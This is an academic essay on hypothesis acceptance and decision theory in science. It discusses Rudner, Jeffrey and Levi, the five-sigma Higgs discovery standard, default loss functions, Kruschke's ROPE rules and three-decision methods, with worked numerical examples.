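If H1 is the hypothesis that priming exists, a Bayes factor of 6 in its favor means the data were six times as probable under H1 as under H0, so publishing that figure does not become a mistake if priming turns out not to exist. Whether to stop collecting data depends mainly on what another 40 participants would cost and how much they might change the odds.

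Whether to pursue a line of work depends heavily on how valuable the answer would be. Jeffrey illustrates this with Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates defends inquiry against the objection that nobody can discover what they don't already know. Jeffrey calculates that if the gain from knowledge is 1,000 times the loss from wasted effort, inquiry is rational even when the chance of success is one in a thousand, so Socrates would not have to believe he was going to succeed. Similarly, scientists can sensibly spend a year on a theory they think is probably false.

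Treating an effect as established is closest to what Rudner meant by acceptance, and here the losses can be quite definite. Suppose the priming laboratory has posterior odds of 6 to 1 and plans ten experiments on how priming works, all of which will be useless if there is no priming. It could first run one large replication, which would settle whether priming exists and would cost as much as one of the experiments.

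If the laboratory starts the ten experiments immediately, it has a 1 in 7 chance of wasting all of them, for an expected loss of 10/7, or about 1.43 experiments. If it runs the replication first, it uses one experiment. It should therefore run the replication. With only five planned experiments, the expected loss from starting immediately would be 5/7, or about 0.71, so it should start immediately.

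This is a complete decision problem, and it involves no use of priming outside psychology. We can also calculate k. If there is no priming, starting the ten experiments wastes nine more experiments than running the replication first. If there is priming, running the replication first wastes one. So k is 9 for the laboratory with ten experiments and, by the same reasoning, 4 for a laboratory with five. Posterior odds of 6 are between these two values of k.

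The example counts against the claim that foundational research contains no well-defined decision problem. But it also shows Jeffrey's difficulty arising within pure science, with the two laboratories in place of the doctor and the vet. Each laboratory has its own k for starting its experiments, and neither k applies to the statement "priming exists". A journal that published a verdict based on one laboratory's plans would mislead the other.

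Part of the trouble is that "accept" covers several attitudes. *Inductive Risk*, which reviews the criticisms of Rudner's argument, cites a 2015 proposal by Hugh Lacey to distinguish endorsing, adopting and holding a hypothesis. In these terms, the laboratory with five experiments could adopt the priming hypothesis for its own work without endorsing it to others.

### Levi on truth and information

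The philosopher Isaac Levi disagreed with both Rudner and Jeffrey. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), he holds that accepting a hypothesis need not mean acting on it for a practical objective. Scientists can treat acceptance as an attempt to find the truth, and judge it only by what a seeker of truth cares about. Kyburg describes the resulting values, called epistemic utilities, as no different in principle from other utilities, except that they are measured in "cogs" (units of cognition) instead of dollars.

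The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* uses the simplest version as an illustration, in which believing a truth has positive value and believing a falsehood has negative value. If suspending judgment counts as zero, a person should believe a hypothesis when its odds exceed the penalty for a false belief divided by the value of a true one. This is the familiar rule with k, but k now compares the values of false and true beliefs rather than effects on patients or profits.

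Truth can't be the only aim, however, because someone who wanted only to avoid falsehood could stick to trivially true statements such as "priming either exists or doesn't". Levi therefore added information as a second aim, and in his 1967 book *Gambling with Truth* he derived a rule for balancing the two.

Suppose a question has n equally informative possible answers, exactly one of which is true. The scientist rules out some answers and accepts that the truth is among the rest. We can write the score as 1 if the accepted statement is true and 0 if it is false, plus q times the share of answers ruled out. Here q represents how much the scientist values information compared with avoiding error. Levi kept q no higher than 1 so that a true statement always scores better than a false one.

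Ruling out an answer that has probability p reduces the chance of being correct by p and adds q/n to the score for information. The expected score therefore rises when p is less than q/n, so the rule is to reject every answer whose probability is below q/n.

For example, suppose a gene is on one of four chromosomes, A, B, C or D, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If q is 0.8, the threshold is 0.8/4 = 0.2, so the geneticist rejects C and D and accepts that the gene is on A or B. This answer has the highest expected score in the table.

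| Statement accepted | Chance of being correct | Share of answers ruled out | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or D | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A, B or C | 0.95 | 1/4 | 1.15 |
| A or B | 0.80 | 1/2 | 1.20 |
| A | 0.50 | 3/4 | 1.10 |

A more cautious geneticist with q = 0.1 would have a threshold of 0.025 and reject nothing. Neither geneticist needs to know whether anyone will use the chromosome map. This is a good answer to Rudner's fourth step, because they can settle how much evidence is enough without considering how serious a mistake would be ethically.

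But somebody still has to choose q. With only two hypotheses, the rule is to declare H1 when the probability of H0 is below q/2, so a q of 0.1 requires a probability above 95% for H1, just as k = 19 did. Kyburg points out that such rules give no guidance if their users may adjust the numbers freely, since one can then justify any reasonable procedure. He says this is as true of shopkeeping as of science. But a shopkeeper can look up the cost of a bad batch in the accounts, while a geneticist has no such source for q.

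The rule's results also depend on how the scientist divides up the question. Suppose A has a probability of 0.46 and the other three chromosomes have 0.18 each. With q = 0.8, the geneticist rejects those three and accepts A, although the gene is more likely to be on one of the other three. If the question were whether the gene is on A, there would be two answers and a threshold of 0.4, and the geneticist would reject neither.

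Publishing "the gene is on A" as an established fact on a 46% probability would be odd, even if a more detailed question justifies a bolder answer. Levi's rule makes more sense as advice to someone trying to answer a particular question than as a standard for what a whole field should believe.

Kyburg adds that counting answers is a crude measure of information. When scientists estimate a quantity, the shortest of several equally probable intervals is the most informative, but there is no obvious way to apply this to a choice between two hypotheses. The value of a hypothesis can also depend on what else it would explain. Levi's approach shows that foundational research can have a decision problem of its own, but it doesn't provide the numerical values needed to solve it.

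### Five sigma and the Higgs boson

On 4 July 2012, the ATLAS and CMS teams at the Large Hadron Collider announced that they had found a new particle. They had been looking for the Higgs boson, which the standard theory of particle physics predicts. No practical use depended on the result, yet physicists required "five sigma" before announcing a discovery, meaning an excess of events at least five standard deviations above what known processes would produce.

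H0 in this case is the hypothesis that known processes, which physicists call the background, produced all the events. If H0 is true, the chance of an excess of five standard deviations or more is about 1 in 3.5 million (or 1 in 1.7 million, counting deviations in both directions). The *New York Times*, in a passage Staley quotes, misreported this p-value as the likelihood that the signal was a chance fluctuation.

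The table gives the results Staley reports, with standard deviations converted into probabilities. The masses are in GeV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass.

| Result | Standard deviations | Chance of so large an excess under H0 |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 2011 data only | 2.9 | 1 in 540 |
| CMS, 2011 data only | 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| ATLAS, at the most favourable mass | 5.9 | 1 in 550 million |
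| ATLAS, anywhere from 110 to 150 GeV | 5.3 | 1 in 17 million |
| CMS, at the most favourable mass | 5.0 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| CMS, anywhere from 110 to 145 GeV | 4.5 | 1 in 290,000 |

Each team has two figures for the combined data because of the look-elsewhere effect. Nobody knew the particle's mass in advance, so an excess at any of many masses would have led to a similar announcement. The chance of a large excess somewhere is greater than the chance of one at a particular mass. For CMS it was about 12 times greater, and accounting for this put the result below five sigma. No single range of masses is the correct one, and the two teams chose different ranges.

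The p-values were only part of the argument. ATLAS found excesses in three of the ways a Higgs boson should decay, and compared their sizes with what the theory predicted. Both teams said they had observed a new particle consistent with the Higgs boson, but did not yet have enough evidence to say it was the Higgs boson.

### Why so strict a standard?

Lindley wondered why physicists demanded such extreme evidence, and O'Hagan put the question to an international mailing list of Bayesians. O'Hagan suggested that five sigma made sense only if the particle was extremely improbable to begin with or if a false announcement would have dire consequences, and he thought neither was true. More than 30 people sent substantive replies.

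Some of their reasons have nothing to do with consequences. The look-elsewhere effect makes a chance excess more likely than the p-value for a single mass suggests. The calculation may also leave out some errors. Physicists had once announced a particle called the pentaquark at 5.6 sigma and later had to withdraw the claim. In another experiment, neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light because of a faulty cable. Someone who thought false positives and false negatives equally bad would still want a stricter standard, because these cases show that small p-values can be misleading.

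Other reasons do concern losses. One respondent mentioned 45 years of searching, billions of dollars, numerous divorces and "tens of thousands of bad airline meals". A false announcement could have damaged the physicists' credibility and cost them future funding. Robert Cousins, a member of CMS, told Staley that a mistaken announcement would have been very damaging because the public was watching closely at a time of scepticism about some scientific claims.

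A rough calculation shows how these reasons combine. O'Hagan supposed that physicists would be willing to announce the particle if they were rigorously 99.99% certain of it, which corresponds to a k of 9,999. The likelihood ratio for the best-fitting signal against no signal is exp(z²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations, and the Bayes factor can't be larger than this. A physicist with even prior odds would therefore need at least 4.3 sigma. The look-elsewhere effect reduced the two teams' results by 0.5 and 0.6 sigma, so allowing for it raises the requirement to nearly five sigma, even without considering equipment faults such as a bad cable.

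With a k of 99, the same physicist would need at least 3.0 sigma before allowing for the look-elsewhere effect. With a k of 9,999 and a prior probability of 90% for the particle, the minimum would be about 3.7 sigma. The standard therefore depends on both losses and prior odds, and one can't infer k from physicists' use of five sigma.

Many physicists expected to find the Higgs boson. Dawid (2014), in *Higgs Discovery and the Look Elsewhere Effect*, criticizes the rigid use of five sigma as a convention that ignores the details of the experiment. According to Staley, Dawid argues that well-founded confidence in the theory limits the look-elsewhere effect, while experimenters prefer to keep such confidence out of the analysis because the theory is what they are testing. The physicist Louis Lyons has proposed different standards for 14 kinds of search, from three sigma to more than eight. They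 depend on the look-elsewhere effect, possible systematic errors, how surprising the discovery would be and how much impact it would have. His standard for the Higgs boson is still five sigma.

### Was the announcement a decision?

Wayne Myrvold, a philosopher of physics, wrote on the day of the announcement that the physicists could either announce a discovery or wait. They would be embarrassed if they announced a particle that didn't exist, but might lose the credit for discovering it if they waited and it did exist. They should therefore announce when they were sure enough for the advantages of being right to outweigh the risk of being wrong.

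The teams also lost fairly little by waiting, since the collider was still producing data. Each had an excess of about three sigma in the 2011 data and could keep collecting data to see whether it grew. Their situation resembled that of the laboratory that can run one replication before starting ten experiments. The small loss from waiting helps explain why k could be large even though nobody's life depended on the answer.

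Staley agrees that there was a decision to make, and that errors would have had bad consequences. Members of each team had to choose how to analyse their data, the teams had to decide to submit papers, and the laboratory's director, Rolf Heuer, had to decide what to announce. Some of the consequences were for physics itself. Once physicists accept a new particle, they assume it exists and start measuring its properties, so a false claim would misdirect their work and a true one would make new work possible. Other consequences were for reputation, money and public trust, though Staley admits that his account of these is more speculative. The ATLAS paper doesn't discuss the consequences of error, and his evidence comes largely from physicists' correspondence. The correspondence shows that they thought the consequences were relevant, but not how much those consequences influenced the choice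 of five sigma.

Physicists did not treat the five-sigma standard as an automatic rule either. Joe Incandela, who was the spokesperson for CMS, told Staley that they consider five sigma neither absolutely necessary nor a guarantee that a result is correct. In 1994, one team claimed only "evidence" for the top quark at 2.8 sigma, and the following year two teams claimed its "observation" at 5.0 and 4.6 sigma.

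A physicist who applies five sigma only because colleagues do may not be thinking about costs. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, considers the unreflective use of conventions as an apparent counterexample to Rudner's argument. He replies that the values involved may be those of institutions or of people in the past. That seems right for five sigma, which physicists adopted partly because of earlier false alarms. But the reply weakens Rudner's conclusion about the individual scientist, who may never have made the value judgement.

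The consequences of error also don't explain why a discovery needs this kind of evidence. Staley argues that discovering something new requires data that would be surprising if the new thing didn't exist, and that physicists recognized this before they used significance tests. When Carl Anderson announced the positron in 1933, he relied chiefly on one photograph of a particle track. He considered whether two electrons could have produced the track by chance. Suitable tracks appeared about once in 500 photographs, so the chance of two in the same photograph was about 4 in a million, and they would also have had to line up. Anderson dismissed the possibility without mentioning the consequences of a mistake.

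The Higgs announcement therefore did involve a decision problem, which was when to announce. Myrvold says that values may affect how certain one must be before acting, but should not affect how strongly one thinks the evidence supports a claim. Heuer had to consider what would happen if the particle turned out not to exist. If he had waited, the excess in the data would still have been 5.9 standard deviations for ATLAS and 5.0 for CMS.

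## Do default loss values make decision theory artificial?

The k of 9,999 derived from O'Hagan's figure for the Higgs boson was not based on any study of the harm a false announcement would do. Critics of decision theory think its users in pure science usually have no better basis for the loss values they choose.

An action is optimal only for a particular loss function. Researchers who can't say how bad an error would be may take their losses from a textbook or a published method. The calculation gives them the best action for those numbers, which may not be the best action for their research. If the priming laboratory uses k = 1 rather than k = 19 only because a textbook does, its "optimal" decision depends on the textbook.

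Schwaferts explains how defaults become common. Statisticians who develop a method assume that its users will supply the right numbers, because these depend on the subject, while the users want statisticians to tell them how to choose the numbers. Few people work on how to choose them for a given subject, so researchers fall back on convention. Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, similarly complains that statisticians have put far less effort into loss functions than into probability distributions.

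### The same loss for either error

The usual default is zero-one loss, which the priming laboratory used when it set k = 1. The number 1 has no special meaning, because the definition in *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) requires only that both errors have the same loss. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* describes the resulting rule, to favour the more probable hypothesis, as common.

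A reasonable argument supports this default. With zero-one loss, the expected loss of a decision is the probability that it is wrong, so a researcher who minimizes it makes as few errors as possible on average. Suppose a psychologist has 100 hypotheses, each with a 60% probability of being true. Declaring all of them true would produce about 40 false claims, and declaring none would miss about 60 effects. Someone who only counts errors should therefore declare all 100. But a textbook author who did the same would publish a book in which about 40% of the claims were false.

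Cressie shows that when there are more than two hypotheses, zero-one loss selects the most probable one. If three theories of priming have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the researcher chooses the one with 40%, even though it is more likely to be false than true. Cressie also points out that choosing the theory with the best Bayes factor is guaranteed to give the same answer only when all the prior probabilities are equal.

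The statistician Art Owen doubts that researchers have the losses that their teachers assume. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*, a 2019 collection by Gelman, Haig and colleagues, Owen calls zero-one loss the "scientist's loss" because it rewards being right. An "advocate's loss" is 0 for deciding in favour of a claim and 1 for deciding against it, whether or not the claim is true. One side in a lawsuit might have an advocate's loss, and Owen suspects that a scientist with a pet theory has a mixture of the scientist's and advocate's losses.

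Suppose the mixture is three quarters scientist and one quarter advocate. Wrongly accepting the theory then has a loss of 0.75, while rejecting it has a loss of 1 if it is true and 0.25 if it is false. A scientist with these losses minimizes expected loss by accepting the theory whenever its probability is above one third, compared with one half under zero-one loss. An advantage of fixed default losses is that scientists can't choose them to favor their own theory.

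### What a conventional cut-off implies

Many researchers never mention losses but still require a certain probability before they declare an effect. We can work out which loss ratio would make their cut-off the right one. If they require a probability of P for H1, then

k = P / (1 − P)

The Bayes factor they need is k divided by the prior odds. The table gives the results for four cut-offs.

| Required probability of H1 | Implied k | Bayes factor needed at even prior odds | Bayes factor needed at prior odds of 1 to 10 |
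|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| 0.909 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 19 | 190 |

The implied k is less stable when researchers apply a cut-off to the Bayes factor itself. Some claim a discovery whenever the Bayes factor is above 10, a practice that Schad and colleagues called unprincipled. With even prior odds, this cut-off implies a k of 10. *Statistical Significance Revisited* reports an estimate that the prior odds in psychology are 1 to 10, though it says the basis is unclear. At those odds, a Bayes factor of 10 makes H1 and H0 equally probable, so the same cut-off implies a k of 1.

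Now suppose geneticists search through thousands of genes, each with prior odds of 1 to 100 of affecting a disease. If they also use a cut-off of 10, they are acting as if missing a gene were ten times as bad as a false claim. This could be sensible if they can check each candidate cheaply. But it would be a coincidence if the convention suited both them and the psychologists.

In 1963 the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman, writing with Savage, explained that the critical value of a likelihood ratio depends on the losses and the prior odds. *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2018) quotes their remark that classical statisticians mostly regard the choice of this value as "entirely subjective". Users of either approach therefore have to choose the value themselves.

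The calculation in the table also assumes that the researcher has only two options. *Familial inference* (2022) describes a test that can accept H0, accept H1 or accept neither. The loss is 20 for accepting the wrong hypothesis and 1 for accepting neither, so the test accepts a hypothesis only when its probability is above 0.95. The paper compares this with a conventional test at the 0.05 level. In the table, a cut-off of 0.95 implied a k of 19, but here k is 1 because the two errors are equally bad. If we know only that a laboratory requires 95%, we can't tell whether it considers false claims much worse than missed effects, or both much worse than having no verdict.

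### One loss for every size of effect

Even a carefully chosen k relies on the assumption that the loss does not depend on the size of the effect. Gelman objected to this simplification in business decisions. Schwaferts calls it the simplification assumption and illustrates it with the coin bet from the paper with Augustin.

In that bet, player B should accuse player A of cheating if the probability of heads is more than 0.106 away from one half. Coins that land heads 62% and 90% of the time both meet this condition, but B's chance of winning is about 53% with the 62% coin and about 1% with the 90% coin. If B has only two hypotheses, "fair enough" and "biased", failing to accuse A has the same loss for both coins.

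This can lead B to the wrong decision. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the coin is fair enough, and a false accusation has a loss of 2. The expected loss of accusing A is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Suppose also that failing to accuse A has a loss of 1 if the coin is the 62% coin and 10 if it is the 90% coin. If the remaining 20% probability is on the 62% coin, the expected loss of staying silent is 0.2, so B should say nothing. If it is on the 90% coin, the expected loss of staying silent is 2, so B should accuse A. With a single loss for all biased coins, B would have to do the same thing in both cases.

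Schwaferts illustrates the assumption by replacing a smooth loss curve with flat steps, and says that their heights are arbitrary. But Schwaferts does not conclude that researchers should stop using hypotheses in decisions. Anyone who knew the loss for every possible bias could calculate the best action directly, without hypotheses. People use two hypotheses because they know less, and Schwaferts asks them to report the assumption openly.

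The simplification may do less harm in foundational research than in business. If psychologists want to know only whether priming exists, denying an effect of 1 millisecond is as false as denying one of 50 milliseconds. A company that makes reading apps would lose much more by missing the larger effect. But few psychologists are completely indifferent to size, since missing an effect of 50 milliseconds would leave a much larger gap in their theories of reading.

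### Kruschke's two rules

The psychologist John Kruschke has described two decision rules that many researchers could apply without choosing a loss. Both use a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), which is a range of values that the researcher treats as zero for practical purposes, and the posterior distribution, which shows how probable each possible effect is given the data.

Under the ROPE-only rule, the researcher accepts the null value if more than 95% of the posterior probability is inside the ROPE, and rejects it if less than 5% is inside. Otherwise the researcher withholds a decision.

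Kruschke recommends the HDI+ROPE rule, which uses the 95% highest-density interval (HDI), the set of most probable values that together contain 95% of the posterior probability. The researcher accepts the null value if the whole interval is inside the ROPE, rejects it if the whole interval is outside, and otherwise withholds a decision.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose psychologists treat any priming effect between −5 and 5 milliseconds as equivalent to zero. Their posterior distribution is bell-shaped, with a mean of 14 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. Only 3.6% of the probability is inside the ROPE, so the ROPE-only rule rejects the null value. But the 95% interval runs from 4.2 to 23.8 milliseconds and slightly overlaps the ROPE, so the HDI+ROPE rule withholds a decision.

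Schwaferts and Augustin (2020), in *Bayesian Decisions using Regions of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, worked out which losses would make each rule optimal. For the ROPE-only rule, H0 is the hypothesis that the effect is inside the ROPE, and H1 is the hypothesis that it is outside. The researcher considers every loss ratio k between 1/19 and 19, and decides only if the same action is best for all of them. This means declaring H1 if its probability is above 0.95 and accepting H0 if its probability is above 0.95, as in Kruschke's rule.

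Schwaferts and Augustin call the range from 1/19 to 19 arbitrary, and the choice of range can change the decision. Suppose an app company knows its k is 4, and there is a 10% probability that the effect is inside the ROPE. The posterior odds are 9, which is greater than 4, so the company should adopt priming. Under the ROPE-only rule, the company would withhold a decision, because the rule allows for a k as high as 19. Schwaferts and Augustin would keep a range but base it on what the researcher knows about the consequences.

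### A loss function built to fit a rule

The HDI+ROPE rule requires a more peculiar loss function. One part of it is for choosing the interval:

loss = width of the interval + c if the true effect is outside it

A wider interval has a greater loss but is less likely to miss the true effect. The best interval contains every value whose posterior density is above 1/c, so the researcher has to find the c that makes it a 95% interval.

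For a bell-shaped posterior, c must be about 17.1 standard deviations. In the priming example, this makes missing the true effect as bad as making the interval about 86 milliseconds longer. If more data reduced the standard deviation from 5 milliseconds to 2, c would have to fall to about 34 milliseconds, but only because the interval must always contain 95% of the probability. It is hard to see why missing the true effect should become less serious as psychologists collect more data.

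The other part of the loss is for describing how the interval relates to the ROPE. The researcher receives a small loss for correctly saying that the interval is inside, outside or overlapping the ROPE, and a larger loss for saying anything else. The two losses can be any numbers, as long as the second is larger. This part of the loss doesn't depend on the true size of the effect, so it only penalizes researchers for misreading their own interval. Schwaferts and Augustin then match the three descriptions to accepting the hypothesis, rejecting it and withholding a decision.

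Schwaferts and Augustin call this foundation "rather artificial", and Schwaferts later explains that its loss values are set to produce particular decisions in particular circumstances. For example, all three correct descriptions must have the same loss; otherwise, the best interval might not be the highest-density interval.

This is a good example of what critics mean by artificial losses, but it is only partly a criticism of Kruschke. He offered a preliminary loss function to show that one could be written down, and called his ideas merely suggestive. He also says that the limits of the ROPE should depend on real costs and benefits where there are any. Consequences can therefore help determine which effects matter under his rule, but they do not determine how certain the researcher must be.

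### A justification for very large samples

*On the Decision-Theoretic Foundations and the Asymptotic Bayes Risk* (2025), published in the journal *Stats*, is more favourable to the HDI+ROPE rule. It presents its decision-theoretic justification as the first for the rule, though Schwaferts and Augustin had already found a loss function that makes the rule optimal. The 2025 paper uses a different one, with four possible penalties:

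- the true effect is outside the interval;
- the researcher accepts H0 although the interval is outside the ROPE;
- the researcher rejects H0 although the interval is inside the ROPE;
- the researcher makes no decision because the interval and the ROPE partly overlap.

One version of the loss also includes the width of the interval. The paper argues that, with either version, the rule's average loss approaches the lowest possible value as the sample grows without limit. With enough data, the interval becomes very narrow and ends up entirely inside or entirely outside the ROPE, so the researcher reaches the correct verdict. (The paper says that the average loss falls to zero. In fact a 95% interval continues to miss the true effect about 5% of the time, but this adds the same loss to every verdict.)

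The rule eventually gives the right answer as data accumulate, which is reassuring because a rule that didn't would be of little use. But the same is true of declaring whichever hypothesis is more probable, and of the ROPE-only rule. The result also holds for any positive penalties, so it can't show which values are appropriate.

It also gives no reason to withhold a decision. When the interval partly overlaps the ROPE, the researcher receives a penalty for making no decision. Rejecting H0 carries no extra penalty, because rejection is penalized only when the interval is inside the ROPE. So with any limited amount of data, a researcher with these losses would do better to reject H0 in such cases than to follow the rule.

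The paper's simulations show how often this could matter. They compare two groups of 10 to 150 people each, with a ROPE from −0.2 to 0.2 standard deviations and 10,000 simulated data sets for each effect size. With no effect, or an effect of 0.35, the average result was still inconclusive at 150 people per group. A conclusive average result required about 60 people per group for an effect of 0.65 and about 20 for an effect of 1.03.

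In studies of ordinary size, the largest part of the loss often comes from making no decision. The paper says that it would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to assign even vague values to such losses in most realistic settings. Its main result avoids this difficulty by assuming samples so large that these losses no longer matter.

### When nobody can calculate the costs

*Statistical Significance Revisited* considers a factory where the costs are known. The factory measures each device it makes and scraps those with high readings. H0 says that a device is good, and H1 says that it is faulty. Scrapping a good device is a false claim, and selling a faulty one is a missed effect. If the readings follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the cheapest cut-off is

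midpoint of the two average readings + (standard deviation² / difference between the averages) × ln(k / prior odds)

Suppose good devices have an average reading of 0 and faulty ones an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. One device in ten is faulty, so the prior odds of a fault are 1 to 9. If selling a faulty device costs nine times as much as scrapping a good one, k is 1/9. The logarithm is then zero, so the factory should scrap every device with a reading above 1. In the table, the unit of cost is one scrapped good device.

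| Cut-off | Good devices scrapped | Faulty devices sold | Average cost per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 0.29 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% | 0.37 |
| 2.58 | 0.5% | 72% | 0.65 |

The last two rows correspond to significance levels of 0.05 and 0.005. Some researchers have proposed lowering the threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005, to reduce the number that later studies fail to confirm. In this factory, the change would raise the average cost by about three quarters. *Statistical Significance Revisited* makes the same point with two examples of its own. In both, the cheapest significance level is above 0.07, which is less strict than researchers normally consider.

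According to the paper, this method does not work everywhere. The paper describes the losses from falsely concluding that there is global warming as intractable, because they differ from one decision to another. In drug development, it argues that minimizing false positives is more reasonable than trying to assign them a loss. It recommends that scientists make the choice and settle on a suitable threshold before they begin.

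The global warming example supports Jeffrey's argument that a hypothesis with many uses has no single k. The drug example is weaker, because a regulator who wanted only to minimize false positives could reject every drug. Regulators must therefore also give some weight to the patients a rejected drug would have helped. Leaving the choice to scientists is sensible if they know more about the consequences than a journal does, but it does not help much if they know equally little, since they may then return to 0.05.

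### Does every threshold contain a loss?

Defenders of decision theory can reply that researchers who refuse to state their losses still act as if they had some. *Statistical Significance Revisited* similarly argues that people who want to report p-values without a threshold use an "undisclosed threshold" if they then judge whether a p-value is evidence against H0. A laboratory that requires a probability of 95% is already behaving as if k were 19, so stating that value doesn't make its rule more arbitrary.

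This is a good argument for stating k, because people can then notice when a convention conflicts with their own views. The geneticists with prior odds of 1 to 100 might be surprised to learn that their cut-off treats a missed gene as ten times worse than a false claim, and they could then change the cut-off.

But it doesn't follow that the geneticists held this view all along. The same cut-off can fit very different losses, as it did for Armstrong and colleagues and in the test that can accept neither hypothesis. The geneticists may have had none of these losses in mind.

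A more basic problem is that we can construct a loss function for any rule. Suppose a laboratory declares an effect whenever its experiment ends on a Tuesday. If we assign a loss of 1 to breaking this rule and 0 to following it, the rule minimizes expected loss, but that does not justify the rule. The part of the HDI+ROPE loss that penalizes misreading the interval works in much the same way.

A less obvious example comes from the Full Bayesian Significance Test, which measures the evidence for an exact hypothesis (H0) such as "the effect is zero". According to *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), orthodox Bayesian decision theorists consider a significance test legitimate only if it minimizes the expected value of some loss function. The paper gives such a loss function for this test. The loss from rejecting H0 is zero if the true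 value is more probable, given the data, than every value H0 allows, and positive otherwise.

Suppose the true priming effect is 8 milliseconds, H0 says that it is zero, and the posterior distribution is bell-shaped around the estimate. If the estimate is 10 milliseconds, every value between 0 and 20 is more probable than zero. This range includes the true value of 8, so rejecting H0 has no loss. If the estimate is 3 milliseconds, only values between 0 and 6 are more probable than zero, so rejecting H0 has a loss even though H0 is false. The loss therefore depends on the data, since the effect and the action are the same in both experiments. The paper takes this to show that losses and probabilities can't always be separated, but such a loss does not measure the harm a mistake would do.

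A better test of a loss function is whether anyone can explain its values without mentioning the rule they produce. The cancer patients' k of 1/6 passes because it comes from years of life. The k of 9 for the priming laboratory with ten planned experiments also passes, because it comes from the number of experiments each mistake would waste. Zero-one loss passes for someone who wants to make as few errors as possible. The range from 1/19 to 19 fails because the only reason to choose it is that it produces cut-offs of 95%.

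### Default values and the theory itself

Losses that fail this test are a problem for the people who use them, but decision theory does not require anyone to use them. Researchers can use the theory to find the best action for a given loss function, whether the losses come from a hospital or a textbook. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* shows that a Bayesian can even receive the loss function after seeing the data and still make the best decision by minimizing the expected loss.

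A laboratory can also check whether its default matters. If its posterior odds are 5,000, it should declare an effect for every k below 5,000, and few psychologists would want a higher standard. If its odds are 6, the default may well matter, and the laboratory could instead report that it would declare an effect for any k below 6. This is another way of reporting posterior odds of 6, so a decision theorist who refuses to invent a k gives readers much the same information as Rouder and colleagues would.

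The criticism has more force against a laboratory that wants to publish a single verdict on whether priming exists. Since no single k suits all its readers, it will probably have to rely on a convention. Schwaferts and Augustin argue that leaving out the loss function would be no better, because a decision unconnected to its consequences is arbitrary too. That is true if somebody has to make a decision. But Schwaferts also advises researchers to begin by listing the possible actions, and says that if this is difficult, there may be no decision to make and a description of the data may be enough.

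## Declining to decide as an option within decision theory

A laboratory with no decision to make has no reason to announce a verdict on priming, and a laboratory that does have one to make may still withhold a verdict because its evidence is weak. The usual two-by-two loss table has no row for withholding a verdict, but one can be added, and statisticians have known how to do so since the 1950s. Rouder and colleagues' advice to refrain from decisions is therefore compatible with using loss functions, even though it sounds like a rejection of them.

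### Silence as a third action

Rice and Krakauer (2023), in *Three-Decision Methods*, trace the idea to the statistician Raghu Raj Bahadur, who suggested in 1952 that researchers should reserve judgement when a test is not significant. In 1960 the psychologist Henry Kaiser described a two-sided test that ends either in a claim about the direction of an effect or in no claim. *Controlling Type III Errors*, a university teaching page, cites Kaiser for the error of inferring the wrong direction from such a test. In 2000, Lyle Jones and Tukey called this approach a "sensible formulation" of significance tests.

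The researcher can declare a positive effect or a negative effect, or declare nothing. Rice and Krakauer assume that the effect is never exactly zero, so the loss table has only two columns.

| | Effect is negative | Effect is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a positive effect | 1 | 0 |
| Declare nothing | alpha/2 | alpha/2 |
| Declare a negative effect | 0 | 1 |

The expected loss of declaring a positive effect is the probability that the effect is negative. The expected loss of silence is always alpha/2. The researcher should therefore declare a positive effect when

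P(effect is negative, given the data) < alpha/2

and follow the mirror image of this rule for a negative effect. With alpha at 0.05, the probability of having the wrong sign must be below 2.5%, because a wrong sign counts 40 times as much as silence.

This rule is almost exactly the conventional test. If the prior is flat (equally spread over all possible effects) and the estimate has a bell-shaped error, the probability that the effect has the opposite sign to the estimate is half the two-sided p-value, so it is below alpha/2 whenever the p-value is below alpha. The two laboratories estimated priming effects of 25 and 10 milliseconds, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate has a 0.6% chance of having the wrong sign, so that laboratory should declare a positive effect. The second has a 16% chance, so that laboratory should declare neither sign.

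There are few alternatives to the losses in the table. In *Knowing the signs*, Rice, Bonnett and Krakauer (2020) considered every possible set of losses for the six cells. Suppose that the two wrong signs are equally bad, the two right signs are equally good, and the loss for staying silent is the same whatever the truth. Subtracting the loss for a right sign from every cell and rescaling gives a loss of 0 for a right sign, 1 for a wrong sign, and a number in between for silence. If that number is 1/2 or more, the researcher never stays silent, because one of the two signs always has a probability of at least 1/2.

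A third action also removes an oddity in the usual account of testing. Researchers who fail to reject H0 generally say that they are reserving judgement, but they plan their studies around the probability of missing an effect, and Rice and Krakauer point out that this error is defined as wrongly *accepting* H0. In *Knowing the Signs*, slides on the same work, Rice, Bonnett and Krakauer compare silence with "not proven", a verdict that Scottish juries could long return alongside guilty and not guilty. They find no equivalent in Neyman and Pearson's tests.

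The loss assigned to declaring nothing can matter a great deal in practice. The ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial compared two ways of guiding the treatment of septic shock in 424 patients. The estimated death rate was 25% lower with the new method, but the p-value was 0.06. The investigators concluded that the new method did not reduce mortality, and others replied that it clearly did. Rice and Krakauer reanalysed the data with three priors, from very sceptical to nearly flat. The probability that the new method was worse was about 7.5%, 4% and 3%, respectively. All three exceed the 2.5% threshold, so the rule is to declare nothing. If a wrong sign counted only 20 times as much as declaring nothing, the threshold would be 5%, and two of the three analyses would favour the new method.

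However, the third action, declining to decide, is often unavailable to people who treat patients rather than make claims. A doctor with a patient in septic shock has to choose one of the two methods. If they were otherwise alike, the doctor should use the new one under all three priors.

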